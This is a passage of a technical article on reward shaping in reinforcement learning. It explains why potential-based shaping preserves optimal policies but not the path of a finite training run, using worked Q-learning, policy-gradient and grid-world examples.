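# Invariance of optimal policies versus invariance of what training actually finds

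## What the invariance theorems prove

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. People who build such systems often change the reward to make learning easier, for example by adding bonuses for partial progress, rescaling the numbers or subtracting a constant. Mathematicians have proved that some of these changes leave the best possible behaviour unchanged. These proofs do not show that training will still produce the same behaviour, because training starts from a particular point, uses a limited amount of data and stops after a finite time.

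### Basic definitions

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, which give the chance of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s,a,s') assigns a number to each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

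A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives after a delay of ten steps adds about 35 to the return.

The state value V(s) under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is positive when the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state. Averaging V over the starting states gives the policy's overall score, J(π). An optimal policy is one with the highest possible score, and an MDP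 can have many of them.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

If the only reward lies at the end of a long task, an agent that acts at random may take a very long time to find it. Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way, and it can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point, since it collected rewards on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

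Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote the bicycle passage and reduce the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the end. Each step forward or back gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. Adding a bonus of 3 to each forward step short of the goal raises the reward for that step to 2. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

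The fix is to subtract the bonus when the agent steps back. If the four states are labelled 0, 3, 6 and 9, and each move's bonus is the new state's label minus the old one's, a step forward adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3. Shuttling back and forth then gives a total reward of −2 per round trip, the same as under the original reward.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. Let Φ, the potential, be a function that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R by

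R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds a term to a reward function R to produce a new reward function R'. Ng and colleagues proved that R and R' have the same optimal policies, whatever the transition probabilities are.

The proof takes a few lines. Write down the shaping terms that a trajectory collects, each with the discount that the return applies to it:

- step 0 adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
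- step 1 adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 2 adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). A sum that collapses in this way is said to telescope. After T steps only the two ends survive, γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these shrinks to zero as T grows, and the shaped return of an endless trajectory is

G' = G − Φ(s₀).

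The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's score from a given start state drops by the same amount, and the same policies still score highest.

The argument never used the word "optimal" until its last sentence, so it proves more than the theorem's headline. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, collect the consequences in one lemma, which holds for every policy, good or bad:

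- V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)
- Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)
- A'(s,a) = A(s,a)
- J'(π) = J(π) − the average of Φ over the starting states

The advantages do not change, because Q and V shift by the same amount. A policy that fell short of the best score by 2 still falls short by 2, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

Shaping can make a task far easier to learn without changing its optimal policies. Suppose the potential Φ equals V*, the state value under an optimal policy. The expected shaped reward of a single step is then the optimal advantage of the action taken, which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. An agent that maximized only its expected next reward would therefore act optimally, whereas in the original task it might have to trace a reward back through hundreds of steps.

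Nobody knows V* in advance, but a rough guess may be enough. According to Klassen's account, the experiments in the 1999 paper included a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, going in a random direction otherwise. Ng and colleagues estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and tried both that function and half of it as potentials.

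### Why no other added term is always safe

The 1999 paper also proves a converse, which people often quote too loosely. If a shaping term F(s,a,s') cannot be written as γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some base reward R, optimising R + F gives a policy that is suboptimal for R. F may still be harmless in a given environment. For example, a bonus of 0.01 does not change the optimal policy if the best action in every state leads by 100. The converse matters to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the dynamics. It covers only added terms; multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies.

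Complete ignorance of the dynamics is a strong assumption. In a grid world, for instance, it allows for jumps between distant squares. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible. Their result requires that, whenever two different next states are possible from some state, two different actions could lead to them, so that the agent might be able to choose between them. Under that condition, bounded potential-based shaping is still the only added term that is safe for every reward and all dynamics that remain possible.

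The same paper has a test for whether a bonus is potential-based. Potential-based shaping gives the same discounted total on any pair of two-step routes with the same start and end. The bonus in the row of states fails this test for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going forward and then back gives 3, while going back and then forward gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Conversely, a bonus that passes the test on all such pairs must be potential-based, provided that any two moves out of a state can be followed by moves to a common next state.

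If the designer knows the dynamics completely, many more changes become safe, and the catalogue below includes some of them.

### Conditions on the potential

The shaping term has to use the same γ as the return, or the terms do not cancel. The potential also has to be bounded, which is automatic when the number of states is finite. An unbounded potential can break a tie between optimal policies. Suppose the states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the agent can either stay or move one to the right, and the base reward is zero everywhere, so all policies tie. Let Φ(n) = γ⁻ⁿ. From state 0, any policy that eventually settles in one state collects −1 in shaping rewards, while the policy that always moves right collects 0, because its leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) equals 1 at every step instead of shrinking to zero.

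Episodes that end cause more problems in practice. If an episode stops in state s_N after N steps, the shaped return is G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent's actions led. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states one step away. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, so the agent should prefer the second. Let the potentials of the terminal states be 1000 and 10, and that of the current state 0. The shaped return is then 1000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the first for every γ above 10/99, or roughly 0.1.

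This does not contradict the theorem. In the infinite-horizon version, the agent can never leave a terminal state, and shaping continues there, adding a reward of γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N) at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. Ordinary training code ends the episode on arrival, so it omits these rewards.

Grześ's remedy is to set Φ(s_N) = 0 whenever an episode ends in s_N. He had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but he explains that this fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier. The rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts off in an otherwise ordinary state, which needs zero potential only in that episode and can keep its usual potential in others. The label of the goal did not seem to matter in the row of states above because that example has only one terminal state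 and no discounting, so every policy that reaches the goal gets the same leftover.

The terminal condition also determines whether adding a constant c to every reward can change the optimal policy. In a task that never ends, adding c is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so the optimal policy stays the same. In an episodic task, the terminal states would need that same non-zero potential, which the condition forbids. The constant then rewards the agent for staying in the episode if c is positive, or penalizes it for staying if c is negative, which can change the optimal policy.

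The 1999 theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed. Later work extended it to potentials that vary with time or depend on the action, and Jenner and colleagues rederive both extensions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) starts from the observation that the guidance in current systems often changes as the agent learns, which the classical guarantee does not cover.

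### Three strengths of invariance

"Invariant" can mean several things here, and they are often confused. A change to the reward *preserves the optimum* if the set of optimal policies stays the same. It *preserves the order of policies* if any two policies, optimal or not, still rank the same way. It *preserves the training run* if every update and every action taken during training stays the same.

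Skalse and colleagues characterize exactly which reward changes preserve the optimal policies in a known environment, and call them optimality-preserving transformations. A change qualifies if there is a function Ψ of the state, which serves as the new optimal state value, such that the expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(s') equals Ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal before and is smaller, by any amount, for all the others. These changes can therefore alter the order of policies below the optimum. For example, if a single state has three actions with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, changing the rewards to 10, 0 and 5 keeps the same best action but swaps the order of the other two.

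Their catalogue contains other changes that are easily confused with one another. One of them, S'-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the reward is 5 in both cases. Changing the rewards to 10 for one outcome and 0 for the other leaves all Q-values unchanged for every policy, so it preserves both the optimal policies and the ordering of policies. But a learner that estimates those Q-values from samples now has noisier samples, and its updates differ from the first one onwards.

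Another change in the catalogue preserves the ranking of individual rewards and keeps zero at zero, but it can change which policy is optimal. Suppose one route gives a reward of 10 once and another gives 6 twice, with almost no discounting. The second route is better, with a total reward of about 12 compared with 10. Squaring every reward makes the first route better, with a total of about 100 compared with 72.

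| Change to the reward | Optimum | Order of policies | Training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potential-based shaping | preserved | preserved | usually changes |
| Multiplication by a positive constant | preserved | preserved | usually changes |
| S'-redistribution | preserved | preserved | usually changes |
| Optimality-preserving transformation, in general | preserved | can change | usually changes |
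| Order-keeping change to individual rewards | can change | can change | usually changes |
| New rewards on impossible transitions | preserved | preserved | preserved |

Skalse and colleagues do not analyze training runs. The last column is based on which rewards a learner receives, and the bottom row is safe because no learner ever receives those rewards. Potential-based shaping has a special case that comes close to leaving training unchanged. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential.

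Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms are often not guaranteed to find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. If training ends on the second-best policy, a guarantee about only the best one doesn't cover it. They left a full description of the order-preserving changes to future work.

### From the optimum to the learned policy

Even an unchanged order of policies is a fact about a ranking, and training does not consult the ranking. It is a procedure with several inputs:

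learned policy = Train(reward, initial parameters, data, budget)

The initial parameters are the numbers that define the agent's policy or value estimates before training starts. The data are the transitions it experiences, which depend partly on chance and partly on its own behaviour so far. The budget is the number of steps or updates before training stops. The set of optimal policies, by contrast, depends only on the reward and the rest of the MDP. The theorem shows that two such sets are equal, but inferring a claim about learned policies from this can fail in two ways.

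**Training may stop short of an optimum.** Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each transition. If it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces the size of its corrections at a suitable rate, its estimates converge to the optimal Q-values from any starting table. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot prevent Q-learning from learning an optimal policy when training is unlimited, but it can when training is limited.

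The row of four states shows why. If the states have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal has potential 0, the direct route gives rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 91. With potentials of 0, −3, −6 and −9 instead, it gives −4, −4, −4 and 109. Without shaping, it gives −1, −1, −1 and 100. The total is 97 in each case, and all three reward functions have the same optimal policy. But an agent that has not yet reached the goal has seen progress rewarded in the first case and heavily punished in the second, so if training stops then, there is no reason to expect the same policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) warn that a terrible shaping function can slow convergence and waste exploration, but add that the damage is limited because the optimal policy does not change. This reassurance holds only if the learner reaches the optimum.

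Designers add shaping rewards to change what happens during training, so a term that left every finite run unchanged would be useless to them.

**There may be several optimal policies.** In a five-by-five grid where moves always succeed, each step gives a reward of −1, and the start and goal lie in opposite corners, there are 70 shortest routes, and following any of them is optimal. Potential-based shaping keeps all 70 optimal but doesn't determine which one a training run will settle on, so a shaped run and an unshaped run can both succeed completely and still end with different routes. All 70 routes earn the same total reward, but the person who has to live with the result may still prefer some over others, for instance if one passes through something that the reward function leaves out.

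## When the whole training run is preserved

Potential-based shaping changes the reward at almost every step, but in some cases the effects on the updates cancel exactly, and a shaped run matches an unshaped one at every step. For learners that estimate values, this happens only if the two runs start from different value estimates.

### Q-learning with a table

After a transition from s to s' with reward r, Q-learning computes the temporal-difference (TD) error,

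δ = r + γ max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a),

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s'. It then adds αδ to Q(s,a), where α is the learning rate.

Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives only the original rewards, but its table starts at Φ(s) for every action in each state s. Suppose that at some point in training the second table still equals the first plus Φ(s), and that both learners now process the same transition. The second learner's error is

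δ' = r + γ max [Q(s',·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)],

where Q is the first learner's table. Since Φ(s') is the same for every action in s', it can move outside the maximum:

δ' = [r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a).

The first bracket is now the shaped reward, so δ' is exactly the first learner's error. Both learners change the same entry by the same amount, so the tables still differ by Φ(s). Since they differed by Φ(s) at the start, by induction they differ by Φ(s) after every update. The proof also works if the first table starts at some other Q₀ and the second at Q₀ + Φ.

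We can check this numerically with the row of four states from the previous section, using the same undiscounted rewards (−1 per step and 100 for the step into the goal). The states, labelled A, B, C and D, have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has potential 0, and α is 0.5. The table gives the Q-value of the action taken, before and after each update.

| Transition | Shaped, starting at 0 | Unshaped, starting at Φ | Unshaped, starting at 0 |
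| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B forward to C | 0 → 1 | 3 → 4 | 0 → −0.5 |
| C back to B | 0 → −1.5 | 6 → 4.5 | 0 → −0.5 |
| D forward to the goal | 0 → 45.5 | 9 → 54.5 | 0 → 50 |

In the first row, the shaped reward is −1 + 6 − 3 = 2, and half of that goes into the table. The unshaped learner that starts at Φ also has an error of −1 + 6 − 3 = 2, but the 6 and the 3 come from its initial estimates. In the three rows, the two learners' values differ by 3, 6 and 9, which are the potentials of B, C and D.

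The errors in the last row match only because the goal has zero potential. Q-learning assigns no future value to a finished episode, so the unshaped learner's error is 100 − 9 = 91 whatever the goal's potential. If that potential were 12, the shaped learner's error would be 103.

Wiewiora notes that the result extends to other TD methods, including Sarsa, which uses the value of the next action actually taken instead of the maximum. It also covers versions with eligibility traces, which spread each error over recently visited states and actions, so equal errors still produce equal updates.

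### Which action rules keep the behaviour the same

The argument so far assumes that both learners process the same transitions, but a real learner's transitions depend on its own choices. Wiewiora's second theorem covers this case for advantage-based action-selection rules, meaning rules whose probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Adding Φ(s) to every Q-value in a state doesn't change those differences, so both learners choose each action with the same probability. If the learners and the environment also draw the same random numbers in both runs, the runs are identical. With separate random numbers, individual runs will differ, but any given course of training is equally likely for both learners.

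The usual action-selection rules all meet this condition. A greedy rule takes the action with the highest value. An ε-greedy rule does the same, except that with probability ε it picks an action at random. A softmax (or Boltzmann) rule chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. After the first row of the table, the shaped learner's values in B are 1 for forward and 0 for back, while the other learner's are 4 and 3. At τ = 1, both learners go forward with probability 0.73, because adding 3 to both values multiplies both exponentials by exp(3), which cancels when they are normalized.

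Rules that use the absolute level of the values do not qualify. If action probabilities were proportional to the values, the shaped learner would always go forward, while the other learner would do so 57% of the time. A rule such as "explore whenever the best value is below 2" would also make the two learners behave differently immediately.

### The exact policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, and each update moves them in the direction that increases the score J(θ) fastest. Shaping lowers the score of every policy by the same constant, the average potential of the starting states. The gradient of a constant is zero, so

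∇J'(θ) = ∇J(θ)

at every θ. The argument needs only that J is differentiable in θ, whatever the form of the policy. An algorithm that could compute this gradient exactly would take the same path with and without shaping, from the same initial parameters. In this case there is no offset to compensate for. Optimisers that use momentum or adapt their step sizes make no difference either, since they would receive identical inputs.

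This also means that shaping cannot help such an algorithm. If the initial policy almost never reaches the goal, J may be nearly flat around it, and J' is then just as flat. Shaping can therefore affect a policy-gradient method only by changing its gradient estimates, which real algorithms compute from a limited number of trajectories.

For example, suppose a one-step task has two actions with rewards of 10 and 5, and a policy with a single parameter θ chooses the first with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). At p = 0.5, the exact gradient of the expected reward is 5p(1 − p) = 1.25. A simple estimator multiplies the reward received by the derivative of the log-probability of the action taken. This derivative is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. Because the episode ends after one step, potential-based shaping subtracts the starting state's potential Φ from both rewards.

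| Φ | Estimate after the first action | Estimate after the second action | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 1.25 |
| 7.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | −5 | 7.5 | 1.25 |

The average gradient estimate is the same for every Φ. But when Φ = 7.5, the value of the state under this policy, a single sample gives the exact gradient. When Φ = 20, every sample of the better action makes that action less likely.

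Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved the general version in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*. They used the update found in most software, which leaves out a factor of γᵗ that the true gradient applies to step t. They point out that this update is not the gradient of any function, so the argument from J does not cover it. Their proof instead shows that, in each sample, the shaping rewards from step t onwards telescope to −Φ(s_t) if the terminal potential is zero. This acts as a baseline, a number that is subtracted from the return and does not depend on the action. Its expected contribution to the update is zero because the action probabilities in a state always sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero.

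The potential can increase or decrease the variance. Gupta and colleagues show that in a one-step task, a positive potential more than twice as large as every available reward always increases it. They add that the optimal state value, the textbook choice of potential, may also increase it early in training, while the policy is still poor.

The choice of estimator can also make the average depend on the potential. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) describes an estimator that adds up shaped rewards, using the critic (the learned estimate of state values) as the potential. It discounts these rewards by γλ per step instead of γ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the potentials telescope as before. Below 1, the potential of each later state remains in the sum with a weight proportional to 1 − λ, so the estimate depends on how accurate the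 critic is. Shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged, so this dependence comes entirely from the estimator.

### Networks and the additive offset

Wiewiora proved his result for tabular learners and left continuous states, where learners need function approximation, to future research. Bahrpeyma warns against claiming the equivalence for neural networks without qualification. An exact version exists, but its unshaped learner has an unusual form.

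Let a network with weights θ produce Q_θ(s,a), and train it on shaped rewards. Its TD error is

δ = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q_θ(s',·) − Q_θ(s,a),

and the update changes θ by α δ ∇Q_θ(s,a). Now take a second learner with the same network and the same initial weights. It trains on the original rewards, and its value estimate is the network's output plus a fixed offset, Q_θ(s,a) + Φ(s). Its TD error is

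r + γ max [Q_θ(s',·) + Φ(s')] − [Q_θ(s,a) + Φ(s)],

which is δ again. The gradient also agrees, because Φ has no trainable weights and so ∇(Q_θ + Φ) = ∇Q_θ. Both learners therefore make the same change to the same weights, and with an advantage-based action rule they go on to choose the same actions. The induction then runs as it did for tables.

Many common additions to training preserve this equivalence. Some learners compute the value of the next state with a delayed copy of the network, and the offset also applies to that copy. A penalty on large weights affects both learners equally because their weights are identical. The argument also applies to actor-critic methods, which train a policy on errors from a learned critic. If the unshaped critic's output is V_θ(s) + Φ(s), its errors equal those of a shaped critic with output V_θ(s), and the policy receives the same updates.

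The offset has to stay outside the network. An ordinary network may have no initial weights that make its output equal to Q_θ + Φ, and even if it does, the gradients at those weights will usually be different. For example, a network might output the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Adding a fixed offset of 3 raises the output from 1 to 4, and so does changing both weights to 2. After one update with an error of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the output is 1.1 × 1.1 + 3 = 4.21 with the offset and 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84 with the changed weights.

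### A change of starting point

For learners that estimate values, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Wiewiora concluded that with a finite number of states, a designer should put the potential in the initial table and leave the rewards alone. But most people who add shaping rewards do not adjust the initial values. They compare a shaped learner with an unshaped one, both starting at zero, and those two runs differ.

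The last column of the first table shows that the learners' greedy choices differ after a single forward step from B. The shaped learner then has a value of 1 for forward and 0 for back, so a greedy rule goes forward the next time. The unshaped learner that started at zero has values of −0.5 and 0, so it goes back.

This condition is easy to overlook. In its appendix, *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) concludes from Wiewiora's result that shaping leaves learning efficiency unchanged, but this is true only if the unshaped learner's Q-values start at the potential, as the appendix's formal proposition specifies.

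The equivalence also helps us judge a proposed potential. Using the optimal state value, V*, as the potential is equivalent to starting every action's Q-value in a state at the value of the best action. The actions start out tied, so the learner still has to find out which ones are worse. Consistent with this, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit of this potential depends on the initial Q-values.

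Adding a constant to every reward can also change training substantially. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to each reward with γ = 0.99 is shaping with Φ = −100, so a learner whose values start at zero behaves like an unshaped one whose values all start at −100. Initial values affect exploration, so this can change which data the learner collects. Starting the shaped learner's values at −Φ, here 100, would reproduce the unshaped run that starts at zero.

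### Where the matches fail

The proofs for tables and networks require the potential to be the same for all actions in a state. A designer who wants to give advice about particular actions needs a potential Φ(s,a) that also depends on the action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that this lowers the optimal Q-values by Φ(s,a), which can differ between actions. If two actions have true values of 10 and 8 and potentials of 5 and 0, their shaped values are 5 and 8, and a greedy rule picks the wrong action. The learner has to add Φ(s,a) back before it chooses.

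The network argument also assumes that training uses the rewards and outputs unmodified. If the software clips each reward to a fixed range, for instance, the shaped reward is no longer the original one plus a difference of potentials. For policy gradients, the match fails when sampled estimates replace the exact gradient, because the updates in a particular run then change even if the average update stays the same. In episodic tasks, all of these results assume the zero terminal potential described earlier.

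### Potentials that change during training

Designers may not have a good potential at the outset and may want to improve it as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this can preserve the optimal policies. Let Φ(s,t) be the potential of state s at time t. If the agent arrives in s at time t and in the next state s' at time t', the shaping reward is

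F = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t).

Each potential enters the sum with the value it had when the agent arrived in the state. The same value is therefore added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀,t₀) under the usual conditions on bounds and terminal states, even if the potential never converges. But if the designer updates Φ(s) between the agent's arrival and departure and subtracts the new value, the two terms no longer cancel. Learners that reuse old data need particular care here.

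When the potential changes during training, the optimal policy stays the same, but the shaped run no longer matches an unshaped run with different initial values. In the row of states, if the potential of C falls from 6 to 2 before the agent first steps there from B, the shaped reward for that step is −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. The shaped learner's value for forward becomes −1, below the 0 for back. An unshaped learner that started at the original potentials has 4 for forward and 3 for back, so it ranks the two actions in the opposite order.

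Devlin and Kudenko conclude that no initial table can guarantee the same behaviour. Their algebra covers only a table that starts at the original potentials. For other tables, they argue that an initial table cannot contain changes nobody knows about yet. Resetting the table after each change would not help, because it would erase what the learner had learned.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem using tabular Q-learning in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for it, either between 0 and 50 or between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route with either kind of shaping, but more slowly than without it. This shows that a shaped run can reach the same policy by a different path. The slowdown is not evidence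 that changing potentials are bad in general, because these were chosen to be unhelpful.

When two agents learn at once, shaping can also change the final policy. In the second test, the first agent's opening move led either to a safe reward of 5 or to a state where both agents had to pick the same action. They received 10 if they matched and −10 if they did not. Agents without shaping learned to coordinate in fewer than 10% of runs. Agents with random, changing potentials did so more often, even when the potentials favoured the state with −10. Shaping did not change the game's equilibria (the joint policies that neither agent can improve on alone), but it changed how the agents explored and therefore which equilibrium they reached.

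Devlin and Kudenko also thought their theorem justified potentials learned during training. Bahrpeyma reads it more narrowly. If the potential depends on the learner's weights or stored data, the shaped reward is no longer a function of state and time, and he does not accept a general claim of invariance for the original MDP.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, study such a case, with a potential equal to η times the learner's current estimate of the state value. They prove that no fixed potential gives the same updates. For the simplest TD method, which learns only state values, the effect has a plain description. Putting ηV in place of Φ turns the TD error into

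r + (1 + η)[γV(s') − V(s)],

which is 1 + η times the error of an unshaped learner with rewards of r/(1 + η). Shaping with η = 1 therefore amounts to doubling the learning rate and halving every reward.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table converges to values that preserve the optimal policy if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). In their experiments on 40 Atari games, γ was 0.99, which puts the upper limit at about 0.005. The best overall value of η, about 2, raised the median score from 45% to 60% of the human level. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games, although they picked the best of six positive values of η for each game after seeing the results. The convergence proof does not cover these runs, both because η is far above its limit and because the learner was a neural network.

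## How an invariant change alters the data the learner collects

A reinforcement learner's actions determine which rewards and states it observes next, whereas a program that learns to label photographs from a fixed collection gets the same photographs whatever it predicts. If an early update makes one action look slightly better than the others, the reinforcement learner takes that action more often and gathers less data about the rest. A constant can determine the direction of that early update even though it cancels out of every comparison between policies.

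In both Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, adding a positive constant to the rewards makes the learner more likely to repeat whatever it happened to try first, and subtracting one makes it more likely to try something else. In Q-learning, the direction of this effect depends on how the shaped rewards compare with the initial Q-values. In policy-gradient methods, it depends on the sign of the reward that enters the update.

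### The first update in Q-learning

Suppose every entry in a Q-learning table starts at the same value, Q_init. The learner takes an action for the first time, receives the shaped reward R' and moves to a state where all entries are still at Q_init. The entry for that action then changes by

α[R' + γQ_init − Q_init] = α[R' − (1 − γ)Q_init].

When the learner first tries an action at the start of training, the action's Q-value rises if the shaped reward R' is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init and falls if R' is smaller. Müller and Kudenko, in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use this condition to work out which actions a potential encourages early on. A greedy learner repeats the action on its next visit to the state if the value has risen, and picks an action it has not tried yet if the value has fallen.

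Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state leaves the optimal policies and the potential's ranking of those states unchanged, but it lowers every shaped reward by (1 − γ)c, except on the last step of an episode. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that the first update is then the same as if Q_init were higher by c. If c is large and positive, each action's estimated value falls when the learner tries it, so the learner moves on to another action until it has tried them all. A large negative c makes the estimate rise instead, and the learner keeps repeating the first action it tried.

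### A perfect potential can still fail

When the potential is the optimal state value V*, optimal actions have a shaped reward of zero and all other actions have a negative shaped reward. Müller and Kudenko tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid where the agent starts in one corner and receives a reward only for entering the opposite corner. They trained Q-learners from four initial values and measured the length of evaluation episodes every 500 steps.

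Learners that started at −1 or at 1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps. Learners that started at 0 or 0.01 did.

The threshold explains both failures. With γ = 0.95, which the paper uses in its later grid experiments, and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, V* is about 0.135 forty moves from the goal, and a step in the wrong direction there has a shaped reward of about −0.013. If Q_init is −1, the threshold is −0.05, so the shaped reward for even the wrong step exceeds it. The step's estimated value rises, and a greedy learner repeats it until it finds a better action through random exploration.

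If Q_init is 1, the threshold is 0.05 and no action exceeds it, so every value falls, but very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update of an optimal action lowers its value from 1 to 0.995. The learner has to try all the actions in a state many times before their values separate.

With an initial value of 0, the estimated values of wrong actions fall while those of optimal actions stay at 0, tied with actions the learner has not tried. The learner found good routes quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle because each exploratory move could lead to a state where untried actions still looked as good as the best one. An initial value of 0.01 removed this problem. The paper calls this value pessimistic about the optimal actions, but by its own condition a pessimistic value would have to be slightly below zero, so the sign may be a misprint.

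### Shifting the potential to fit the table

Setting the initial values by hand is easy in a table and awkward in a neural network. Müller and Kudenko therefore adjust the potential instead. They add a constant to all non-terminal potentials, chosen so that every shaped reward except the last in an episode changes by b. If the task's ordinary reward per step is r, the right choice is

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r.

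The first update then raises an action's value exactly when γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is positive, whatever the initial values and the ordinary reward.

They tested this on the same kind of grid, using a potential based on the distance to the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they trained learners from initial values of −1, 0 and 1. For each initial value, only the runs with the matching b reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With γ = 0.95, the matching values are −0.05, 0 and 0.05, so a difference of 0.05 per step determined whether a run reached the optimal policy in that time.

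When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift worked less reliably, with some runs converging very quickly and others not at all. For an initial value of 0, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. To preserve the optimal policy, the potential has to be zero whenever an episode ends, and here a time limit ended episodes after 250 steps. An episode that ended far from the goal therefore finished with a jump from a large negative potential to zero, which the learner received as a large positive reward. Some runs kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out, and a learner with a limited budget could get stuck doing this.

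When a potential is positive, a small step forward can produce a negative shaping reward, because discounting subtracts more than the step adds. With γ = 0.95, moving from a potential of 10 to one of 10.5 gives 0.95 × 10.5 − 10 = −0.025. A learner with initial values of zero and no other reward would avoid repeating that step, even though it was in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using potentials that grow exponentially, so that each step forward multiplies the potential instead of adding to it.

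They also tried the shift with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network in place of the table. They ran it on two standard control tasks, with ten training runs per setting.

In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for every step until it fails. The potential was higher the closer the pole was to vertical. With b at or below zero, shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones and ended with better policies. With b above zero, the shaped agents' performance stayed close to zero. The end of the episode is again a likely reason. With γ = 0.99, setting b = 1 lowers the potentials by 100, so dropping the pole brings a large positive shaping reward.

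In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it receives a reward of −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 led to policies that solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the −1, did best. The time-limit trap from the grid did not appear in Mountain Car.

In both tasks, Müller and Kudenko ignored the network's initial Q-values, which mostly lay between −1 and 1. They point out that updating a network for one state changes its output for others, so its estimates for a new state may have changed before the agent gets there. The first-update condition, which is exact for a table, is therefore only a rough guide for a network.

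### Constant reward shifts in deep Q-learning

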